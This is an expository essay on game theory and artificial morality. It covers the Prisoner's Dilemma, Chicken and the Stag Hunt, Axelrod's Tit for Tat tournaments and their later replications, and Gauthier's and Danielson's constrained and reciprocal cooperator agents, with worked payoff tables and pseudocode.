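In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the copier gives up a point whenever it meets a cooperator, which counts as self-constraint by Danielson's standard. In the Stag Hunt it gives up nothing, and an observer couldn't distinguish it from an agent that only maximizes its own score. Because the same program is moral in one game and merely prudent in the other, a builder can't justify calling it moral by citing the code alone.

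Chicken is the awkward case. Copying a cooperator means giving up a point there too, but so does copying a defector, because the copier gets 0 when it could have yielded and got 1. Copying a defector also cuts its score from 3 to 0. You could equally call this standing up to a bully at your own expense or letting the sea in because your neighbour is lazy.

Philipps sorts players by how they treat cooperators and defectors, and gives each type a different name in each game. The scores in brackets are what each type earns against a cooperator and then against a defector:

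| Reply to a cooperator | Reply to a defector | In the Prisoner's Dilemma | In Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | The Naive (2, 0) | The Soft (2, 1) |
| Cooperate | Defect | The Reliable (2, 1) | The Righteous (2, 0) |
| Defect | Cooperate | The Inconsistent (3, 0) | The Bully (3, 1) |
| Defect | Defect | The Cautious (3, 1) | The Tough (3, 0) |

The copier is Reliable in one game and Righteous in the other. Philipps thinks highly of the Reliable but has mixed feelings about the Righteous, whom he compares to a driver who enters a junction on a green light despite seeing another car coming from the side.

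His more disturbing finding is that bullying pays. The Bully is tough with the soft and soft with the tough, which would be irrational in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken it earns the best available score against either move. In other words, the Bully is simply the self-interested player. Philipps concluded that Chicken has fewer types of behaviour that are both moral and rational, and that lawmakers may have more reason to intervene in situations that resemble it. He got this from the order of the payoffs, without running a tournament, and it assumes that the Bully can tell what the other player will do. (Two Bullies waiting on each other are stuck, which is one of the problems that led Philipps to consider rules that respond to other rules.)

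He also held that players win cooperation by promises in the Prisoner's Dilemma and by threats in Chicken. We can check this with the copier. Suppose the first player knows what rule the second will follow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a self-interested second player would defect whatever happened, so the first player defects and both get 1. Against a copier, the first player gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and so cooperates. The promise to return cooperation makes the difference, since even a selfish player would have answered defection with defection.

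In Chicken, the first player can defect against a self-interested partner and collect 3, because the partner will give way. The partner can't prevent this by promising to return cooperation, since the first player would get only 2 by cooperating, but can prevent it by threatening to answer defection with defection, which would leave the first player with 0. The Tough, who make only the threat, force the first player to yield and take 3 for themselves. The copier makes the same threat but returns the cooperation, settling for 2. So if the copier deserves any moral credit in Chicken, it is for not taking full advantage of a threat that worked.

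### Which game do people think they are in?

The points or money at stake do not alone determine which game people are playing, because they may care about other things. The sociologist Peter Kollock proposed that people see social dilemmas as assurance games, and published his experiments in 1998 in a collection that Danielson edited. He gave members of college fraternities a hypothetical Prisoner's Dilemma and found that they were more willing to cooperate with a member of their own fraternity than with outsiders, whom they punished vindictively.

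A small change in the payoffs is enough to produce the effect Kollock described. Suppose that exploiting a fraternity brother would bother you as much as losing 1.5 points. Your payoff for exploiting him then falls from 3 to 1.5, below the 2 you get for mutual cooperation. If he feels the same way, the two of you are in a Stag Hunt and need only trust each other to cooperate. With a stranger, the original payoffs still make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

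Kollock's evidence is limited because the game was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by being generous, and because a willingness to cooperate is not enough to identify the game. Someone who would hate to exploit a brother and someone who would love to but thinks it wrong will both cooperate. An experimenter therefore has to find out how people rank the four outcomes as well as what they choose.

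Anyone writing an agent faces the same ambiguity. You can program it to copy the other player's move in a Prisoner's Dilemma, or you can subtract 1.5 from its payoff for exploiting a cooperator and let it maximise. When moving second, the two agents behave identically. But the first gives up points when it cooperates with a cooperator, while the second gets its highest payoff by doing so because of the penalty. The builder should therefore report the points at stake separately from any moral concern added to them. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the agent solved a moral problem or never faced one.

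### What the table leaves out

A payoff table shows how each outcome affects the players, but not how it affects anyone else. Two petrol stations in a price war are a common example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they cooperate by keeping prices high at the expense of every driver in town. The two prisoners in Tucker's story also harm others by cooperating, if they did commit the robbery. An agent that reliably reaches mutual cooperation would do well in both games, even though it would be fixing prices or helping to cover up a crime. A builder can add the drivers as players, but must first notice that they matter.

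Payoff tables also leave out rights. In Chicken, the two drivers have identical payoffs, so the table is the same whichever of them has the green light. In the division game, an equal split seems fair when we know nothing about the players, but less fair if one of them baked the cake or the other has not eaten for two days.

The table also doesn't record why anyone acted. A farmer who works on the dike because of a promise gets the same number as one who works because the neighbours are watching. This is a serious omission for anyone who thinks morality is mainly about motives.

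The objection to putting every benefit on a single scale is fairly strong for Chicken. In that game, losing face scores 1 and death scores 0, and a program that adds up scores over many games counts three humiliations as equal to one triumph.

### Does the Prisoner's Dilemma explain real cooperation?

Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), both philosophers of social science, make the sharpest attack on the game in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*. They count almost 16,000 articles about the game since 1960 and argue that very little of this work has explained anything outside the laboratory. They focus on Axelrod's account of the truces in the First World War trenches because it is the most famous detailed application and arguably the best.

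Some of the history fits Axelrod's theory. When one side broke a truce, the other retaliated in a limited way, and truces collapsed once headquarters began ordering raids that the soldiers could not fake. But retaliation was typically about three times as strong as the offence, whereas Tit for Tat would have matched it. Breaches were also common, although two Tit for Tat players would never have committed any. Northcott and Alexandrova read the historian Tony Ashworth as showing that truces held only about a quarter of the time, even less than the third that Arnold reports. The truces also lasted partly because soldiers turned them into rituals and came to feel morally bound by them. Axelrod conceded that his theory did not cover this and suggested that it would be easiest to model as a change in the payoffs, which might make it a different game.

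Northcott and Alexandrova add that the soldiers already understood reciprocity, so the model did not even help historians notice it. They find a similar pattern in other fields. Biologists reviewing the field in 1995 knew of no case of cooperation between unrelated animals in which the payoffs were known to form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Psychologists have run thousands of experiments with the game, but mostly to study influences that are not in the payoff table, such as friendship between the players or the labels on the moves. Kollock's study of fraternities is an example.

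This is a convincing criticism of the Prisoner's Dilemma as an explanation, but a demonstration has to meet a lower standard. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, describes a simulation as an existence proof that certain results are possible from a given set of assumptions, and says that such work aims to illuminate basic principles more than to represent any particular case accurately. One clear case of conflict between individual and common advantage is enough to show that a program can handle such a conflict, and the table provides one. Northcott and Alexandrova mention that people admired the game from the beginning for making this conflict so clear. Their criticism still applies to the trench study, however, because Axelrod stated there that his main goal was to explain what happened.

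Northcott and Alexandrova agree with the historian of economics Mary Morgan that the story told with a game is an essential part of it, because the story connects the payoff table to a situation. Binmore regards such stories as little more than reminders of who gets which payoff. He is right as far as running the program goes, but anyone who says the program is about dikes needs an accurate story. The builder therefore has to ask each farmer whether repairing the dike alone would be worse than losing the farm. If it would be, the farmers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agent written for Chicken will go out to repair the dike when it would have done better to stay home.

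## Writing a rule for repeated games

The rule "do what the other does" worked in a single round only because the other player moved first. When both players move at once, an agent cannot see the move it should copy. In a repeated game, it can copy the other player's previous move or base its choice on any other part of the history of play.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, R must also be greater than the average of T and S. Otherwise the players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other. Payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 meet this condition, because mutual cooperation earns each player 2 per round, while taking turns earns an average of 1.5.

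### Tit for Tat as a program

Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats whatever the other player did last:

```
if this is the first round:
    return "cooperate"
otherwise:
    return the other player's previous move
```

*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) prints the Fortran version of Tit for Tat that Axelrod used. His software gave every program six numbers before each move: the other player's last move, the round number, the two running scores, a random number and the program's own last move. Tit for Tat uses only the first. Its working part is a single line that sets the output equal to that number. It needs no instruction for the first round because the software supplied an imaginary earlier round in which both players had cooperated.

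Another way to write such a rule is as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and what happens in the round determines the next state. Tit for Tat needs two states and starts in state 1:

| State | Move | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| **2** | Defect | 1 | 2 |

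The table makes rules easy to compare. Grim Trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for ever. It has the same two states and the same moves, and differs only in staying in state 2 when the other player cooperates.

Here are ten rounds of Tit for Tat against an unconditional defector:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
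| **Tit for Tat's move** | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | |
| **Defector's move** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | |
| **Tit for Tat's payoff** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **9** |
| **Defector's payoff** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **12** |

Two copies of Tit for Tat cooperate in all ten rounds and get 20 each. Two unconditional defectors get 10 each. Tit for Tat loses its match with the defector, but if each agent plays one match against each type, Tit for Tat averages 14.5 and the defector averages 11. Tit for Tat can never outscore its partner in a match, since it exploits the partner only after the partner has exploited it.

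### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, explains that existing research offered little guidance on playing the repeated game well. Most experiments used people who were seeing it for the first time. He therefore invited game theorists to submit programs, and received 14 from people in psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology. He added a fifteenth called Random, which chose each move with equal probability.

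Every program played every other program and a copy of itself, for 200 moves per game. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so constant mutual cooperation earned each player 600 points and constant mutual defection earned each 200. Axelrod ran the tournament five times. Tit for Tat, which Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points per game.

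Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, not counting the last couple of moves. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504. None of the others were nice, and the best of them averaged 401. The nice programs scored about 600 against one another, and there were enough of them to raise each other's averages considerably.

The entry called Joss shows what went wrong for the rest. It played Tit for Tat, except that it defected 10 per cent of the time after the other player cooperated. In one game against Tit for Tat, both cooperated until Joss defected on move 6. Tit for Tat defected in reply on move 7, Joss did the same on move 8, and the two kept taking turns to defect. On move 25 another of Joss's random defections set off a second series, and from then on both programs defected on every move. Joss won the game 241 to 236, but its score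 was very poor.

A more ambitious program, Downing, estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate after Downing cooperated and after it defected, then chose whatever would score highest in the long run. It began by assuming that its own moves made no difference to the other player, so it always defected on its first two moves, and many programs punished it. With a more optimistic starting assumption, it would have won the tournament with an average of 542. Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have averaged 532. Axelrod had sent that program to the contestants as a sample, but nobody submitted it.

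For the second tournament, Axelrod received 62 entries from six countries, many of them from computer hobbyists. Axelrod (1980) stresses in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that these entrants could learn from the first round. Because they no longer knew how long a game would last, they couldn't plan a defection for the final move. Each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which gives a median length of 200 moves. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths in advance (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves) and used them for every pair. Rapoport resubmitted Tit for Tat, which won again.

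Axelrod attributed its success to four main traits: it is nice, provocable (it retaliates when the other player defects), forgiving (it returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does), and not envious (it does not aim to outscore its partner). He also thought it helped that the rule was simple enough for others to understand.

A nice program could still score badly. Grim Trigger is nice and differs from Tit for Tat by one entry in the automaton's table, but Axelrod reports that it came 52nd of 62 in the second tournament, the worst result of any nice program. If a partner defected even once as an experiment, it never cooperated again. Words like "nice" describe patterns of moves, however, and a nice program may have been written only to raise its own score.

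### What later researchers found

In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed the scores of the first tournament. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent each group's winner to a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, Tit for Tat won only 11 per cent of the tournaments. When they ranked the programs by matches won instead of points, Tit for Tat came last because it had won no matches.

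The second result follows from the rule itself and matters only if the aim is to beat the partner. The first is less damaging than it sounds. The programs that originally placed second and sixth won more than half of these finals between them. Each scored 600 against Tit for Tat's 595, which are the scores that result when a program cooperates for 198 moves and defects on the last two. They would also have scored 600 by cooperating to the end, so defecting gained them nothing, but it lowered Tit for Tat's score by five points. In one final that Rapoport and colleagues describe, this was enough for the sixth-placed program to win by 1,796 points to 1,795. Their broader point still stands, because Axelrod never justified his choice of format or his measure of success.

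The code of Axelrod's first tournament is lost, but the entries for the second survive. Knight and colleagues got the old Fortran running on modern computers and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat had the highest average score and won 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in the original, won about 31 per cent. It usually behaves like Tit for Tat, but it can escape a series of retaliations, and every 25 moves it checks whether its partner looks random or hostile. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so Borufsen's program might well have won with different random numbers.

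Champion, a rule named after its author, moved the most among the leaders, falling from second place to twelfth. It counts how often its partner cooperates, but the surviving code does not reset the count between matches, so its treatment of a new partner could depend on what the previous one had done. Knight and colleagues corrected this error, which a table of scores could not have revealed, with one line of code. They could not establish whether it had affected the 1980 result, because Axelrod may have run each match separately.

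Knight and colleagues also found that the mix of original entries favoured Tit for Tat. Programs cooperated on 75 per cent of moves, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with it. When the researchers added up to four newer programs, in more than 78 million combinations, Tit for Tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the tournaments, depending on how many were added. But in a tournament of 272 programs, the highest-ranked original entry was Borufsen's, which came 16th.

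In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) tested 195 programs in about 45,600 tournaments with randomly chosen entrants and conditions. No program did well everywhere. They keep Axelrod's advice to be nice and to reciprocate, with adjustments for the conditions, but reverse his warning against envy and recommend being "a little bit envious". They also recommend being clever and matching the population's average level of cooperation.

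In the tournaments most like Axelrod's, ten of the top 15 programs had been through automated training. This result is slightly less impressive than it looks because they had trained against programs from the same library as their tournament opponents. To explain the winners, Glynatsi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the trained programs cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. This finding is more important for ethics, because anyone who takes the winner of a tournament as a guide to moral behaviour would have to approve of exploiting weak opponents.

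### When is Tit for Tat an equilibrium?

An equilibrium is a better test than a tournament score of whether two Tit for Tat players have any reason to change, because it depends only on the game and not on who enters the tournament. Let *w* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. A payoff in the second round then counts for *w* times its value, one in the third round for *w*² times its value, and so on.

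Suppose your partner plays Tit for Tat. Your partner's next move depends only on your last one, so you are only ever in one of two situations. Either you have just cooperated (which is also how the game starts) or you have just defected. A best reply can make the same choice each time you are in the same situation, which leaves three courses of play to compare:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
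|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected total** | 2/(1 − *w*) | 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*) | 3/(1 − *w*²) |
| ***w* = 0.2** | 2.5 | 3.25 | 3.125 |
| ***w* = 0.5** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ***w* = 0.9** | 20 | 12 | 15.8 |

Always cooperating does at least as well as always defecting if 2/(1 − *w*) ≥ 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*w*, so *w* must be at least one half. Always cooperating does at least as well as alternating between defecting and cooperating if 2/(1 − *w*) ≥ 3/(1 − *w*²). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w*² gives 2(1 + *w*) ≥ 3, so *w* must again be at least one half. Two Tit for Tat players are therefore in equilibrium when the chance that play continues is at least one half.

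For other payoffs, Axelrod gives the threshold for the chance of continuing as the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With his own payoffs the threshold is two-thirds, and the chance of continuing in his second tournament was over 0.99.

The result holds only if the players don't know which round is the last. If both know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round. Both will then defect in it whatever happens before, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

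Even with an uncertain ending, Tit for Tat has a weakness that the calculation does not cover. Suppose one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident. If the other retaliates as the rule requires, they take turns defecting and average 1.5 per round. If the injured player ignores the accident, both go back to earning 2. Sigmund (1998), in *The Social Life of Automata*, concludes that Tit for Tat is not a social norm in the strict sense, because a player in this situation would gain by departing from it. His example of a rule that does qualify is Contrite Tit for Tat, an automaton with three states. It keeps track of which player is in the wrong, and after defecting by mistake it accepts one round of punishment without retaliating.

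### The folk theorem

Tit for Tat is not the only stable rule, since mutual defection is also an equilibrium, whatever *w* is. No rule is best against every partner. An agent does best against an unconditional cooperator by defecting from the first move, but if *w* is more than one half, it does best against Grim Trigger by cooperating from the first move. An agent that does not know which partner it has cannot be sure of choosing the best first move.

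The folk theorem covers any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by some pattern of moves, provided each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves against an opponent determined to keep their payoff down. If play is likely enough to continue, there is an equilibrium that produces those averages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player can guarantee 1 per round by always defecting. A threat to defect for ever is therefore enough to sustain any achievable pair of averages that are both above 1.

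Some of these equilibria are unpleasant. Suppose Ann cooperates in every round, while Bob cooperates twice, defects once and then repeats the pattern. Bob averages 7/3 per round and Ann averages 4/3. If either departs from this arrangement, the other defects for ever. With *w* = 0.9, Ann is most tempted to defect in the round before Bob is due to. If she defects then, she can expect 3 + 9 = 12 from that round on, but if she keeps cooperating she can expect about 13.4. So it is in her interest to let Bob exploit her one round in three.

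Bob's rule can therefore be as stable as a fairer one, and Sigmund says it is hard to predict which of the many stable norms selection will favour. Someone looking for the single best rule must then choose among these norms, and the game's payoffs are not enough to decide between them.

### Prudence or morality?

Axelrod set out to explain how cooperation can arise among egoists without a central authority. Gauthier and Danielson call this cooperation prudence because it benefits the cooperator in later rounds, and they use a one-shot game as the test of morality.

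Philipps accepts Danielson's method but objects to limiting the word "morality" in this way. He argues that selfishness and morality are connected in so many places that a broad term is more useful, and that reciprocity is one of the biological roots of morality. To show how simple reciprocity can be, he describes large predatory fish that let small fish clean their teeth. The large fish do not recognise their cleaners and would eat them anywhere else, but both species recognise the place where the cleaning happens. Philipps argues that a study of morality should include such reciprocity, but he doesn't claim that it amounts to morality in the modern sense, which he says we can no longer reduce to such origins.

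In *Natural Justice* (2005), the economist Ken Binmore treats moral rules as conventions that evolved to help people settle on one of the many equilibria in the repeated games of social life. A rule that is not an equilibrium will not last, because somebody gains by breaking it. On this view, stable norms of reciprocity are the most we can expect from ethics.

Binmore is persuasive about which norms can survive, but the arrangement between Ann and Bob would survive too. He can reply that people use a sense of fairness to choose among equilibria, and would reject this arrangement as unfair. But then fairness distinguishes the moral equilibria from the others, and a demonstration would have to include fairness as well as reciprocity in the program.

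The disagreement between Danielson and Philipps is easier to settle. A Tit for Tat program shows that a very simple agent can sustain a practice that benefits both sides and can protect itself reasonably well from cheats. This is worth knowing whether or not one calls it morality. It does not show self-constraint, except in one odd case. The players in Axelrod's first tournament knew that move 200 was the last, so that move was in effect a one-shot game. If the other player had cooperated on move 199, Tit for Tat cooperated on move 200, and if the other player cooperated again, it got 3 points when it could have had 5 by defecting. It did so only because its rule ignores the round number. An agent cannot show constraint by copying in a game that really is one-shot, because there is no earlier move to copy.

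## Writing a rule that responds to the other player's principle

Even in a one-shot game, an agent may know something about its partner before it moves. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier proposed using that knowledge to cooperate with people who share your principle and defect against everyone else. Gauthier's "straightforward maximizer" chooses whichever move has the higher payoff given what the other player will do, so she always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. His "constrained maximizer" gives up that higher payoff when her partner shares her principle.

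*Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh, 1989) collects the passages in which Gauthier spells this out. The constrained maximizer is ready to cooperate in ways that would give fair and nearly optimal results if everybody did the same, and she does cooperate when she can expect to benefit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual cooperation fits that description, and benefiting means getting more than the 1 point that mutual defection gives, even if it is less than 3. Gauthier denied that she is a cunning egoist, writing that constrained maximization "is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

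### Why constraint might pay

In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel describes how Gauthier sets two arguments against each other for the case where everyone can see everyone else's disposition perfectly.

The first argument holds the partner's move fixed, like the usual argument for defection. Being straightforward then earns you an extra point if your partner will cooperate, and doesn't lower your score if your partner will defect.

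In the second argument, your partner's move depends on which kind of maximizer you are. Constrained maximizers can see that a straightforward maximizer will cheat them, so they defect against her and she gets 1. They cooperate with one another and get 2 each. Gauthier accepted the second argument and rejected the first, because the first assumes that people will cooperate with you just as often when they can see that you intend to exploit them. Sobel disputes that conclusion.

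The second argument holds for partners whose move depends on your disposition, while the first holds for partners who would cooperate with you whatever you were like. Danielson later built an agent to exploit these unconditional cooperators.

### How well must people recognise one another?

Gauthier called people translucent rather than transparent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Whether constraint benefits a person then depends on how often people judge correctly.

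His calculation uses three probabilities. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, the constrained maximizer mistakes the other player for one of her own kind and gets exploited with probability *q*. In every other case both players defect. The share of constrained maximizers in the population is *r*.

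With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, everyone starts from the 1 point for mutual defection. A constrained maximizer gains a point when she meets another and they recognise each other, which happens with probability *rp*. She loses a point when a straightforward maximizer takes her in, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximizer gains 2 points whenever she exploits somebody, which happens with probability *rq*. The averages are:

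- Constrained: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- Straightforward: 1 + 2*rq*

The first is larger when *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by *rq* gives *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

Gauthier's general version sets the best payoff at 1 and the worst at 0, with *u*″ for mutual cooperation and *u*′ for mutual defection. Constraint then pays if

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/(*r*(*u*″ − *u*′))

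The first term compares what a successful exploiter gains with what two cooperators gain. The second reflects the risk of being exploited, which grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. Dividing the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 by three gives *u*″ = 2/3 and *u*′ = 1/3. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1/*r* − 1, so their sum is again 1 + 1/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
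|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***p*/*q* must exceed** | 11 | 5 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.11 |

If *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2, constrained maximizers average 1.35 and straightforward maximizers 1.2 in an evenly divided population. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, the averages are 0.91 and 1.04, even though *p* and *q* are unchanged. Even when everyone else is constrained, constrained maximizers do better only if successful recognition is more than twice as likely as being fooled.

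Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the model by adding accidental exploitation, in which one constrained maximizer recognises another and cooperates but the other fails to recognise her and defects. In this game the addition helps Gauthier. Suppose each recognises the other with probability 0.8, independently. Both succeed 64 per cent of the time, and Gauthier's formula treats all other meetings as mutual defection, which gives an average payoff of 1.64. But in 32 per cent of meetings only one succeeds, so one player gets 3 and the other 0. Counting these meetings at their average of 1.5 raises the overall average to 1.8.

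Franssen still thinks the argument fails as an account of rational choice. He argues that it works for a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, but not for rational players who are all choosing their dispositions. In the formula, with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.3, constraint does better only if more than half the population is constrained. If everyone else is constrained, a constrained player averages 1.9 and a straightforward one 1.6. If everyone else is straightforward, the averages are 0.7 and 1. So people choosing dispositions are in a Stag Hunt, and each needs to know *r* before choosing, although *r* is the result of what they all choose.

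However, a computer tournament can fairly be described as a population of simple rule-followers. Franssen's objection therefore weakens Gauthier's claims about rational people more than it weakens a demonstration in which a builder adds one program to a known set of others.

### Danielson's two cooperators

Danielson turned the constrained maximizer into a program. In his version of the game, as Philipps describes it, two players meet once, and each can predict the other's move because it knows the other's strategy. He wrote the agents in Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of facts and if-then rules. The user enters a query, and Prolog tries to prove an answer from those facts and rules. Prolog suits this task because one agent's rule can include a query about what follows from another agent's rule.

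In plain words, the conditional cooperator works like this:

```
if the other player will cooperate with me:
    return "cooperate"
otherwise:
    return "defect"
```

The reciprocal cooperator asks one more question:

```
if the other player will cooperate if I cooperate
and will defect if I defect:
    return "cooperate"
otherwise:
    return "defect"
```

The reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own. Philipps uses two merchants to explain how it differs from the conditional cooperator. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price but won't give the goods away. The reciprocal cooperator sells at a fair price only to customers who bargain for it.

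These are the scores when each agent meets each of the others and a copy of itself. Each row shows what the agent named on the left earns:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
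| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The conditional cooperator gets 2 points with its own kind and, unlike the one-line program that always cooperates, never gets 0. It scores one point less than the defector against unconditional cooperators and one point more against each of the two discriminating agents. If an agent meets all four types equally often, the averages from top to bottom are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 2.

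The reciprocal cooperator is the only agent in the table that ties for the highest score against every opponent. It still constrains itself in Danielson's sense, but only when it gets something in return. When it meets a conditional cooperator, it settles for 2 although defecting on a cooperator scores 3.

The 2 in the bottom right corner rests on an assumption, which is that two reciprocal cooperators can reach agreement. Philipps doubts it. Neither can afford to commit itself first, because the other is an agent that exploits anyone whose cooperation is already certain. If both defect, the entry is 1. The reciprocal cooperator's average against the four types then drops to 1.75, level with the conditional cooperator's. In a population made up mostly of reciprocal cooperators, the conditional cooperator would be well ahead, with nearly 2 points a meeting against nearly 1. (Two conditional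 cooperators also need some way to stop waiting for each other's answer, but Philipps thinks that either can safely go first.)

The table also describes a new game, in which people choose programs and the programs choose moves. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in this game, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allowing conditional strategies can produce a larger game that is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, in the sense that the selfish outcome is again the only equilibrium. Two conditional cooperators are in equilibrium, since no replacement program would earn either player more than 2. So are two reciprocal cooperators, if they can agree. But two unconditional defectors are also in equilibrium, because nothing earns more than 1 against a defector, so transparency makes cooperation stable but doesn't guarantee it.

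### Levels of reflection

Philipps complains that Danielson's Prolog programs run but that nobody can grasp them intuitively. He suggests sorting rules by what they respond to. At level zero a rule is just a move, C or D. A first-level rule responds to the other player's expected move, so it needs a reply to C and a reply to D, which makes four possible rules. A second-level rule responds to the other player's first-level rule. It needs a reply to each of those four, which makes 2⁴ = 16 rules. A third-level rule needs a reply to each of the 16, which makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536. (The number of fourth-level rules has almost 20,000 digits.)

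The conditional cooperator is a first-level rule because it can decide from the other player's expected move alone. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator can't be a first-level rule, because it has to defect on an unconditional cooperator and cooperate with a conditional one. Both of those players will cooperate with a cooperator, and a first-level rule has only one reply to cooperation. The reciprocal cooperator must therefore know what the other player would have done if treated differently.

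Any rule can also be written at a higher level than it needs, which makes the two agents easy to compare:

| Partner's first-level rule | Conditional cooperator's reply | Reciprocal cooperator's reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | C | D |
| **Do the same** | C | C |
| **Do the opposite** | D | D |
| **Always defect** | D | D |

They differ only in the first row. Writing rules out this way lets a reader see whether the author has forgotten a case.

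Philipps also uses the notation to show how a computer might have found both rules without a philosopher devising them. A genetic algorithm treats rules as strings, cuts them and recombines the pieces. At the first level, "always cooperate" is CC and "always defect" is DD. Cutting both in the middle and swapping the ends gives CD, the conditional cooperator, and DC, the Bully from Chicken. At the second level, these two are CCDD and DDCC. Cutting them after the first letter and swapping again gives DCDD, the reciprocal cooperator, and CDCC, which cooperates with unconditional defectors and defects against conditional cooperators. Philipps doesn't expect CDCC to succeed. He did this on paper and chose where to cut, so it shows that the rules are closely related, but not that a search would reliably have found them.

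He also suggests why second-level rules seem moral or immoral in a way that first-level rules don't. In the tradition of the philosophers Christian Thomasius and Immanuel Kant, law concerns outward behaviour and morality concerns what is inside a person. A second-level rule responds to another player's principle, which is something inside that player.

### The "moral monster"

Danielson defended the reciprocal cooperator with Gauthier's own reasoning, which justifies constraint by the cooperation it brings. An unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever you do, so constraining yourself gains you nothing, and a rational agent ought to take the 3 points.

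In *Moral Artifice*, Gauthier (1988) replied to Danielson, Annette Baier and Jean Hampton, who had reviewed his book. According to Philipps, Gauthier answered Danielson by calling the reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson's 1992 book, *Artificial Morality*, has a chapter with that phrase as its title, followed by a question mark.

His defence, as Philipps reports it, is that conditional cooperators support unconditional cooperators, who in turn support the defectors that exploit them. The table bears this out, since a defector scores more than 1 only against an unconditional cooperator. If reciprocal cooperators drive unconditional cooperators out of the population, defectors lose their only source of extra points, though whether this would happen depends on how the population changes. Philipps compares the policy to that of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to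 starve the foxes, an example he takes from Gauthier.

The defence doesn't fit the program very well, because nothing in the reciprocal cooperator's code checks whether any defectors are present. In a population of only unconditional cooperators, it will still take 3 points from each of them, although there are no defectors to starve.

Philipps, writing in Germany in the early 1990s, translated the farmer's policy into rules for people. One rule would be to get rid of careless consumers to reduce the income of profiteers, and another would be to get rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He found a similar pattern of argument in Jeremy Bentham's defence of usury, which held that usurers serve society by shaking people out of their sluggishness. The German criminal code of 1871 originally omitted usury, but legislators soon added it. Philipps thought Danielson's attempt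 to deduce morality from rationality fails once one pictures real people in place of rabbits and foxes. He still took the investigation seriously, because people use arguments of this form in politics and law.

Philipps also doubted that the reciprocal cooperator is clearly the more rational of the two. Its readiness to exploit gives others a good reason to distrust it, which causes the stalemate when two reciprocal cooperators meet. Bargaining also takes time. Philipps cited the sociologist Max Weber on American department stores, where customers could rely on finding the lowest feasible price without haggling. Weber considered fixed prices a great commercial success and traced them to religious and moral motives.

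The model can easily include a penalty for bargaining. The reciprocal cooperator's only advantage over the conditional cooperator is the extra point it takes from each unconditional cooperator. If it loses 0.2 points per meeting by asking its additional question, it comes out ahead only when more than a fifth of the agents it meets are unconditional cooperators. The claim that it is more rational therefore depends on it regularly meeting enough agents it can exploit.

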